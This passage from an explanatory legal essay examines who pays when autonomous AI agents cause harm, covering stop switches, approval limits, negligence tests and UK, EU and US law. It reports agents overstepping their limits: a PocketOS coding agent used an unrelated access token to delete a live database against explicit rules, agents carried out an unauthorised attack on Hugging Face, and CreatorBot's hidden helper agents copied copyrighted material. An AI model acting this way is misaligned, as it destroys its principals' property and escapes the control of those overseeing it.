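The switch may also break. An agent that can't reach it can either keep running, which engineers call failing open, or halt, which they call failing closed. Hemingway recommends failing closed, though the first sample program in the post lets the agent run when the setting is missing. Failing closed is safer for solvent orders, but a fault in one switch can then stop every agent in the company. Nadella wants companies to test continuously how their systems behave in failures as well as in successful tasks. Without such tests, the printing company might not learn whether its switch fails open or closed until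 an emergency.

### Limiting what the agent cannot undo

A company can have the power to halt its agent without slowing the agent down, as long as it doesn't use that power. Critics can reply that a company which checks everything its agent does might as well do the work itself. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, and the evidence on approval fatigue supports it, but it is a much weaker argument against requiring the power to halt. How much autonomy the agent keeps depends on which actions the company limits in advance.

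Suppose the purchasing agent takes 200 actions in a week. It looks up stock or compares prices 150 times, sends 40 emails asking for quotes and places 10 orders, two of them for solvent. A manager needs two minutes to check each action.

| Actions that need approval | Checks per week | Manager's time |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Emails and orders, which the company cannot simply undo | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
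| All orders | 10 | 20 minutes |
| Solvent orders | 2 | 4 minutes |

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions removes three quarters of the checks, but most of those that remain are for harmless emails. The company does better if it also considers how much damage each irreversible action could do. It could require approval for solvent orders, cap total spending on paper and let the agent send requests for quotes freely. The agent would then do 198 of its 200 weekly actions without waiting for approval.

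A manager who sees two requests a week may also read them more carefully. In Anthropic's test, people refused the dangerous command more often early in a session than late. But most people allowed it even early on, so the solvent orders should also have a hard limit, such as a list of products the ordering system will accept.

The company can't let the agent decide which orders are risky enough to need approval, because the limit would then be only another instruction to the model. The ordering system can decide instead, using facts it can check, such as the product code, the seller and the amount. Some harm will still get through, because small reversible mistakes can add up and nobody can write a rule for every case. The company then has to halt the agent, which it can't do at night unless someone with access to the switch is on call.

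## The case for making the deployer pay

Suppose a printing company's purchasing agent orders far more solvent than the warehouse can safely hold, one night when nobody is on call. After the delivery, vapour builds up and a fire destroys the building next door. The neighbour never dealt with the agent and has no contract with anyone who built it. Supporters of deployer liability argue that the printing company should pay, even if it can show that nobody could have stopped the agent once it had started.

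Those who would make the deployer pay point out that the company chose the task, gave the agent a purchasing account and kept the money it saved by not employing a buyer. It could also have left solvent off the list of products the agent may order. If the company keeps the gains while its neighbours bear the losses, it has little reason to give up an agent that does more harm than good. A neighbour seeking compensation also knows whose warehouse burned, but may never find out who trained the model.

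On this view, the company can't excuse itself by saying that it was unable to stop the agent, because switching on an agent that nobody can halt may itself have been careless. Similarly, a driver who sets off without working brakes does not escape liability by proving that the car was impossible to stop. The main objection is that many deployers have little real control over the agents they buy.

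### Putting a price on a missing stop

US lawyers often explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The barge owner's employee had been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could have called for help in time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P of an accident, the size L of the loss and the burden B of taking precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

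B < PL

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

As with checking orders, the test is whether the precaution costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose the printing company faces a 1% chance each year of a $10 million fire. A working stop, with someone on call to use it, would cost $50,000 a year and cut that chance to 0.2%. This would reduce the expected loss by (0.01 − 0.002) × $10 million, or $80,000 a year. That is more than the stop costs, so leaving it out looks negligent.

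Now suppose the stop works as designed in only half of emergencies and does nothing in the rest, so the yearly chance of a fire falls only to 0.6%. The stop then saves $40,000, less than its cost, and leaving it out no longer looks negligent. It has to work in at least 62.5% of emergencies to pay for itself.

Other precautions change the answer too. Suppose a list of permitted products costs $5,000 a year and by itself cuts the chance of a fire from 1% to 0.4%. Leaving out the list would be plainly negligent. But once the company has the list, the stop saves only another $20,000.

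| The stop | Chance of a fire without it | Chance with it | Expected loss it saves each year | Share of fires it would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as designed | 1% | 0.2% | $80,000 | 80% |
| Works half the time | 1% | 0.6% | $40,000 | 40% |
| Works as designed, on top of the product list | 0.4% | 0.2% | $20,000 | 50% |

The last column matters because the neighbour must also prove causation, usually by showing that the fire would probably not have happened if the company had taken care. A stop switch that works as designed would have prevented four fires in five, but one that works half the time would have prevented only two in five. On these figures alone, the neighbour would lose on causation as well. But a court would look at the particular fire, and logs might show that the company had plenty of time to use the switch.

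Courts rarely have figures like these. Nobody has measured how often purchasing agents cause fires, and judges usually tell juries to ask what a reasonable person would have done. The formula still shows what the two sides would argue about. The neighbour would say the stop was cheap and reliable, and the company would deny both claims.

If no way to stop the agent is available at any price, the only precaution left is not to run it, and the burden of that precaution is the money the company would give up. If the agent saves $60,000 a year but creates $100,000 a year in expected losses, running it fails the test and is careless. If it saves $300,000 a year with the same expected losses, running it passes, and the neighbour has to bear the cost of the fire.

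Even in the first case the neighbour might struggle. Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that courts generally judge how carefully people carry on an activity and seldom ask whether they should do less of it. A company that must pay for every fire has to consider both.

### When reasonable care leaves a risk

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Under US law, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity, such as blasting with explosives, is already strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous.

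Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify. The Restatements are summaries of US case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, and they bind a court only so far as the courts of its state have adopted them. Under section 520, a court considers whether

- the activity carries a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
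- the harm is likely to be great
- reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- the activity is not a matter of common usage
- the place is unsuitable for it
- its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The factor about reasonable care creates a difficulty for a deployer that could not stop its agent. To defeat a negligence claim, the deployer wants to show that no sensible precaution would have prevented the fire. But that is also evidence that reasonable care could not eliminate the risk, which favours strict liability. If the deployer instead argues that ordinary precautions would have been enough, the neighbour will ask why it didn't take them.

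A federal appeals court relied heavily on this factor in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the railway wanted the shipper to pay regardless of fault. Judge Richard Posner refused, because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to encourage that care. A court could reason the same way about the solvent order, since a list of permitted products would probably have blocked it.

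The other factors make strict liability even less likely for ordinary business software. As more companies use agents, it becomes harder to argue that running one is uncommon. Buying paper and solvent is useful and seldom dangerous, and a wrong order usually costs money without hurting anyone or damaging property. An agent that controls pressure valves in a chemical works more closely resembles blasting, but a court might find that the chemical process is the abnormally dangerous activity, whether a person or an agent runs it. The argument for strict liability would be strongest for an agent that could do severe physical harm and that nobody knew how to contain.

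### Blaming the software

In California, a deployer cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars this defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban does not make the printing company liable for everything its agent does. The neighbour must still prove negligence or another ground for the claim. The company can also still argue that the fire was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the supplier was partly at fault.

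TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In September 2025, senators added the wording that protects other defences, so the same logs could still reach a jury. The company could use them to argue that nobody could have expected such an order, but not that the agent acted alone. How much AB 316 changes will depend on how strictly judges enforce that distinction.

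The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with the defence, so the law was a precaution. Its example of a failed attempt was *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. In 2022 the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy required passengers to apply before they flew, and the airline refused to pay.

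The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this, reasoning that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including fees.

Decisions of this tribunal do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. It did not buy anything or choose its own steps. The case supports the limited point that a company is responsible for the information its software gives customers. The tribunal held Air Canada liable even though the correct policy was published elsewhere on its site.

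Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (the controller) must compensate people for damage from unlawful use unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. In *GP v juris* (April 2024), a company kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected, and blamed an employee for not following instructions. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was not enough to escape liability. A deployer probably could not escape liability just by showing that its agent had ignored the prompt.

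Regulators have also held organisations responsible for what their automated systems do. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for how it handled the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. One violation was using nationality in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky.

However, a supplier may share the responsibility. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. All these rulings concern personal data, so they would help a job applicant whom an agent rejected but not the printing company's neighbour.

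### The FTC and the language of tools

In the United States, the most prominent recent statement of the case came from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had said a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

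These remarks are one official's opinion. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, stresses that no rule, statute or court decision backs them. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads them as creating a "de facto federal standard" under which companies need logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied. That is a commentator's prediction about enforcement, and no FTC rule requires every deployer to keep such logs.

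Five days later, a senior FTC official said the agency planned to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The investigation, which began earlier in the year (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*), concerns possible dangers to consumers and covers agents that got out of control. The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

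In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, because it had built the agents and was running them. The inquiry's focus on developers therefore need not count against making deployers pay. Ferguson's remarks about people who give instructions to tools apply to OpenAI as a deployer, and they would also apply to a printing company that instructs an agent someone else built. They don't settle how a developer and a deployer should divide the loss when they are separate companies.

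Ferguson's earlier record suggests some reluctance to blame the toolmaker alone. In September 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that selling a tool with lawful uses is not enough for liability unless the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025.

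The comparison with a tool works less well if the agent disobeys. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. A deployer in that position can truthfully say it never told the agent to do that.

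Supporters of deployer liability can answer that the agent could only use access that people had left available to it. This is a stronger argument than relying on the instruction, because it also covers an agent that misunderstands or ignores its instructions. The argument is still limited, because PocketOS was not the only company that could have prevented the loss. According to Brinsa, the cloud platform deleted the data without asking for a second confirmation.

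### How English law reaches the deployer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar position to California's without a new statute. Its non-binding statement of July 2026 applies the existing private law of England and Wales to unintended harm, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, a lawyer in the taskforce's expert group, lists what the statement leaves out, including data protection, public authorities' use of AI and how AI systems form contracts. The statement therefore covers the solvent fire but not whether the company is bound to buy forty pallets of paper.

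The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain. Someone with no contract, like the neighbour, will usually have to rely on a negligence claim.

#### A gap where the employee used to be

The taskforce rejected vicarious liability for an AI system because an employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong that the victim could also have sued the employee for, and nobody can sue software.

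If a human buyer carelessly orders too much solvent, the neighbour can recover from the printing company by proving that the buyer was careless. If the agent makes the same mistake, the neighbour has to prove that the company itself, or someone working for it, was careless. A company could therefore make itself harder to sue by replacing a person with software.

#### Negligence by the people in charge

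Negligence law covers much of this gap. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer "and/or" deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on the system's abilities and on how closely someone supervised it or should have supervised it. The neighbour need not show that anyone foresaw this particular order. A company that lets an agent buy flammable liquids should expect that it will sometimes buy too much.

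"And/or" leaves open how liability is divided between developer and deployer, but other parts of the statement put more of it on the deployer. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care over uses it could not foresee, because such a model has so many possible uses. The developer of a narrow product, such as a tool for reading medical scans, is more exposed to liability. The taskforce also accepts that courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further.

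The taskforce says that, to take reasonable care, professionals who use AI will probably have to investigate a system before they adopt it, understand it well enough to use it for clients and keep a person overseeing its output. Failing to oversee the output is likely to be negligent. A printing company is not a professional adviser, but a court could apply similar reasoning to it and would then have to decide what counts as oversight. Given the evidence on approval fatigue, a manager's approval of 200 actions a week without reading them should not count for much.

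The taskforce also considers cases where nobody can reconstruct why a system acted as it did. A&O Shearman reports that courts may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. If a printing company recorded the time of the order but not its size, the judge might therefore be more willing to believe the neighbour's account.

Several negligent parties can contribute to a harm that none of them would have caused alone. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Each negligently releases the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution past a threshold. The claimant may need to show only that each plant materially contributed to the damage. English courts have mostly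 used this principle in industrial disease and medical negligence cases, but the taskforce sees no reason in principle why it should not apply to AI cases.

A deployer's inaction can also count against it when it sues. If the printing company sues the supplier over the fire in the company's own warehouse, the court may reduce the damages because the company was partly to blame. One of the taskforce's examples of such fault is a user who fails to step in when errors first appear.

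#### Duties that the deployer cannot hand over

Some duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, stay with an organisation even when it gives the work to someone else. A hospital owes such a duty to its patients, and an employer must provide its staff with a safe system of work. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust, a public hospital organisation, that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps. It can then ask the developer for a contribution under a 1978 statute.

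This could matter to the electrician injured by the solvent fumes. An electrician on the company's payroll could rely on the employer's duty, perhaps without proving that the company was careless in using the agent. The neighbour would have to prove negligence, and a visiting contractor probably would too, even for the same injury from the same order.

It is less clear whether someone else must have been negligent. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which the UK Supreme Court made an organisation answer for the negligence of a contractor to whom it had handed over its duty. Software cannot be negligent, so a strict reading would require a careless developer. On Mishcon de Reya's broader account of the taskforce's view, the organisation is likely to be liable whenever the AI caused harm that the organisation had a duty to prevent.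 A court will have to choose between these readings. Outside these duties and a narrow set of defective physical products, English law generally gives no compensation without fault or a contract.

#### When the ability to prevent publication matters

In defamation law, control can create liability. Suppose the printing company lets its agent post supplier ratings on the company's public website, and the agent falsely writes that one seller waters down its ink. Under the taskforce's approach, a publisher is anyone who participated in the publication or authorised it. The printing company probably qualifies, because it deliberately used the agent to post publicly in the course of business.

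The model's developer only licensed the model, but Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that even such a developer may count as a publisher if it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication. After a complaint, the developer may be able to block the false claim if it hosts the model, but not if the company downloaded it.

A company that manually reviews posts before they appear is also more likely to be considered their publisher, and therefore to be liable for defamation. Yet failing to review an agent's work can be evidence of negligence. The printing company would gain little by avoiding review, since deploying the agent to publish can make it a publisher anyway.

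### Agency law and the right of control

Some American lawyers want to fill the gap the taskforce leaves by treating an AI agent more like a human one. Agency law governs people who act for others, such as a buyer who places orders for an employer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) describes a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another may act on the principal's behalf, "subject to the principal's right of control". An employer is vicariously liable for employees because it has the right to control how they do their work.

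An employer's liability depends on its right to direct the worker, even when it cannot exercise that right. A delivery company cannot escape liability for a careless driver by showing that the driver's phone was off. If courts treated AI agents the same way, the printing company would be liable because it was entitled to direct the agent and withdraw its access, even if nobody could have done so at three in the morning. The neighbour would still have to show that the agent did something that would have been careless if a person had done it.

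Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin support part of this idea in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), arguing that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This rule would address the problem in English law, because the neighbour's claim would no longer depend on whether a person or a program had placed the order.

However, agency law fits AI agents poorly. Unlike software, a human agent agrees to act, owes loyalty to the principal and can be sued. The law firm Colligan Law notes that lawyers have traditionally regarded a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and quotes the New York State Bar Association's view that agency law must adapt. It is also uncertain who holds the right of control when a supplier hosts the agent and can change its instructions without asking the deployer.

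Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents. They argue that these agents are software, which nobody can manage through rewards and penalties like staff. They would instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, such as an agent exceeding its authority. Part of their solution uses application programming interfaces, through which one program sends requests to another. For example, a seller's interface could refuse any order for more than a set amount of solvent.

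This is a good reason to build better interfaces but a weaker argument against vicarious liability. Making an employer pay is partly meant to influence the employer, and having to pay damages influences the printing company whether or not it affects the company's software.

In criminal law, a lot can depend on whether an act was carried out by software or by an employee. At a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack, the law professor Paul Ohm said the published reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But the main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, and no human at OpenAI asked for it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person "and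 yet no one could be liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, touched on the same statute. According to Techdirt, the technology blog where Masnick and Moody write, the court held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt notes that working out which person is the harder problem.

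## The case for making developers and suppliers pay

Suppose someone at the printing company does notice the solvent order in time. The agent runs on the supplier's servers, only the supplier can pause it, and the support line doesn't open until nine, when the drums are already on a lorry. Supporters of deployer liability would say that the company should never have switched on an agent it could not pause. Others argue that if the deployer could not stop the agent, whoever could should be liable.

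Supporters of making developers and suppliers pay argue that having to pay for harm changes behaviour only if the payer can do something about the harm, and that it seems unfair to blame a company for something outside its power. The main objection is that developers and suppliers don't decide what their customers let an agent do.

### The least-cost avoider

The argument about behaviour comes from law and economics. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, now often called the least-cost avoider. That party will take a precaution if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Anyone else made to pay must either buy a more expensive precaution or accept the losses.

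The choice of who is liable matters more because not everyone can bargain easily. A neighbour whose building burns down has no part in the deal between deployer and supplier, and a deployer can't ask for a repair to a fault it doesn't know about. If everyone could bargain easily, the choice would matter less, because deployers could pay the supplier to add a pause button.

A hypothetical supplier has sold the same purchasing agent to 2,000 companies, 100 of which store flammable liquids. Preventing three kinds of failure might cost the following.

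| Failure | Cost if the supplier prevents it | Cost if the deployers prevent it | Least-cost avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent confuses bundles with pallets | $200,000 for one repair | $1 million (2,000 companies at $500 each) | Supplier |
| The agent orders more solvent than a warehouse can hold | $2 million (100 warehouse surveys at $20,000 each) | $500,000 (100 lists of permitted products at $5,000 each) | Deployers |
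| Nobody can pause a run at night | $300,000 for a pause button | Impossible, because they can't change the supplier's software | Supplier |

Which party is the least-cost avoider depends on the failure, and it is not always the party that could have stopped the agent. The supplier may have the only pause button, but a list of permitted products would have blocked the solvent order before anyone needed to pause the agent.

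A developer or supplier can fix a fault for every customer at once. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a crash in October 2023, when another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi's software mistook the resulting crash for a sideways collision and pulled over instead of staying still, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles, a repair that no passenger could have made.

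Courts seldom know what each precaution would have cost. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested that they ask the easier question of who was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. If the fault is in the model, that is usually the developer, which may see the same failure at many customers. If the problem is a crowded warehouse, it is the warehouse's owner.

### The moral crumple zone

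The argument about fairness owes much to Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that a person working beside an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

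One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang recount that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety management.

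The manager who approves the printing company's orders could end up in the same position. If 200 requests arrive in a week and one of them is wrong, the log will show the manager's approval beside it.

The comparison is weaker for the company as a whole, because it chose to buy the agent. Elish wrote mainly about individuals, who rarely choose the systems they work with. How much choice a company has depends on its size. A bank can ask a supplier for test results and a pause button, but a small printing firm usually has to accept the product as sold.

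### Knowledge in one place and control in another

Reed and colleagues argue that nobody has a complete picture of the system, and that the parties in the chain rarely have both knowledge and control. The printing company, for example, controls its stock system but may not know that the model misreads units. It could ask the developer, but it may not know what to ask for, and the developer may regard its test results as confidential.

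Sometimes nobody has the missing knowledge. The developer may train the model not to ask users needless questions, the supplier may leave the unit off the stock figures, and the company deploying the agent may set no cap on orders. Each choice is defensible, but together they lead to an order for forty pallets. Reed and colleagues therefore object to rules that cover only the deployer.

They would still hold the deployer primarily responsible, and would hold the other parties responsible according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

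UK financial regulation offers two ways to do this. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource work to make sure their suppliers tell them about anything that could seriously affect the service. Suppliers have responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A scheme introduced in 2025 also lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, which brings that supplier under direct supervision. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to come under this scheme by the end of the year.

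They also see drawbacks. Foreign governments may object when another country regulates their companies, and a developer that sells worldwide could face contradictory rules. Regulators may also lack the expertise to understand what suppliers tell them.

Their argument is about regulation, which can give each company in the chain a different duty before anything goes wrong. Claiming damages after a fire is harder, because the neighbour usually has to show what a particular company did wrong and that this caused the loss.

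### When the design hides the agent's work

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way for courts to trace harm through an AI system to the people who shaped it. A court would look at the goal the developer built into the system, the dangers that had shown up in the system's tests and logs, and the safeguards the developer chose.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches helper agents that copy copyrighted material from websites, and the software doesn't tell the user about them. If the copyright owner sues, the developer may argue that the user should have stepped in. US law calls a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability a superseding cause. Mukherjee and Chang answer that the user's failure to intervene can't be a superseding cause if the developer's design kept the user from seeing what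 the agents were doing, because the failure was then a foreseeable result of that design.

A different user might tell CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. Mukherjee and Chang would place much of the blame on that user, though the developer could still be liable for building a tool so easy to misuse.

Their argument concerns agents the user can't see, but much of it also applies to an agent the user can watch but not stop. If the supplier provides a dashboard but no pause button, it can foresee that customers will fail to pause the agent. But the printing company's position is weaker than the CreatorBot user's, because the company could have found out there was no pause button before switching the agent on. In most US states, a jury could divide the damages between the company and the supplier according to fault.

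This is an academic proposal, and it helps only when the evidence shows who made which choice. For cases where nobody can separate the causes, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), also by Mukherjee and Chang, proposes strict or no-fault schemes covering whole enterprises or sectors. The neighbour would no longer need to find a careless engineer, but lawmakers would still have to decide which companies fund the scheme.

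### Who answers for a car that drives itself

The clearest legal model is the Automated Vehicles Act, which the UK Parliament passed in May 2024 for England, Wales and Scotland. Most of the Act's system for approving cars is not yet operating. The government said in June 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it or the road so they can intervene immediately. If someone has to, that person remains the driver. The safety principles for approving cars must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers".

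Each approved car has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". Responsibility moves between them as follows.

| Stage | Person in the driving seat | Company behind the car |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but still responsible for matters such as insurance | Answers to the regulator for the driving |
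| The car asks the person to take over | Still immune until a set period ends | Must have designed the car to give a clear signal and enough time |
| The period has ended | Responsible as the driver, even without having touched the wheel | Must have designed the car to cope safely if nobody responds |

Some cars will have no user-in-charge at all. A licensed operator then has to oversee the journey, and the people inside are only passengers.

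The regulator can fine the company behind the car, order it to fix a problem or withdraw its approval. The company also commits a crime if it withholds certain safety information from the regulator. This addresses part of the problem that Reed and colleagues describe, because the company that knows how the system fails can't legally keep that knowledge to itself.

The immunity covers prosecution, and a separate 2018 statute covers compensation. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, whether or not anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. It may exclude or limit its liability if the policyholder altered the software without permission or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

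### From cars to purchasing agents

A similar law for purchasing agents would make the supplier responsible for orders that the agent places alone. The printing company would become responsible once the agent had asked a manager for a decision and given the manager enough time to make it.

Reed and colleagues warn that it is hard to generalize from rules for machines such as self-driving cars because the rules are so specific to one activity. A regulator can compare a car with human drivers because driving is a single, familiar task. Reed and colleagues suggest requiring other AI systems to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. That might work for buying paper, if someone has measured how often human buyers make mistakes, but there is no agreed measure for most work.

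A deployer also changes an agent far more than a driver changes a car. The printing company writes the agent's instructions, connects it to a mailbox and gives it a purchasing account. If the company later connects the agent to the payroll system, the supplier's tests no longer cover the system in use.

The handover is also difficult because an agent can request help only if it detects a problem, and the agent that ordered forty pallets detected none. Self-driving cars can also fail to detect danger, but their makers have to satisfy a regulator before the cars go on the road. Britain has no general approval scheme or compulsory insurance for purchasing agents.

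This approach to liability fits best when the supplier hosts a finished product with a fixed set of tools, and with spending limits that customers can't raise, because the supplier is then in much the same position as the car company. The worst fit is an open model that a business has downloaded and adapted, because the developer may not know that the agent exists.

### Defective software under EU law

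The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers software of every kind and requires no approval scheme. It was adopted in October 2024 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so an AI purchasing agent already on sale stays under the old rules, although lawyers may dispute which rules apply after a major update.

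Member states have until the same day to pass national laws. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The directive does not apply in England.

It classifies software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Mukherjee and Chang explain that American courts have often refused to do this, so claimants have had to prove negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of an AI chatbot, but Mukherjee and Chang doubt that the reasoning extends to agents that only carry out tasks.

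An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so it would be a poor defence to argue that the agent acted by itself.

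#### The manufacturer's control

Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises components, updates or changes, or if it is able to supply updates, even if it never does.

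A supplier that can update the purchasing agent overnight has control under the directive, even if it can't halt an order that is already going out. The directive therefore attaches liability to the power to repair an agent rather than the power to stop it. Developers and suppliers of hosted software nearly always have the power to repair it.

A company that substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. A supplier that retrains an open model could fall under this rule. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

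The directive also helps people who can't see inside the software. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer still has an important defence if it can show that the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in its control would not have let anyone discover the defect. Countries may restrict this defence for some products. The defence would not help much with confused units, which ordinary testing can find.

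#### Whose losses count

Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for some kinds of damage. If the printing company were in the EU and its agent were defective, the directive would treat the losses in the running examples as follows.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The electrician's injury and lost wages | Yes | Personal injury |
| A neighbour's house | Yes | Private property |
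| A self-employed neighbour's workshop | No | Property used only for work |
| The printing company's own warehouse | No | The company is not a natural person |
| The bill for forty pallets of paper | No | Purely financial loss |
| A job applicant's unfair rejection | No | Discrimination alone does not count |

The directive therefore gives injured people a strong claim against developers and suppliers, but does little for a deployer whose agent wastes money or deletes its database. The deployer has to rely on its contract or national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help claimants prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

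### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether a supplier can be liable for discrimination, which the EU directive does not cover. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of human resources software, after applying unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used its hiring tools. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

Federal employment law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, meaning someone who acts on the employer's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday could be such an agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants, which employers traditionally do themselves.

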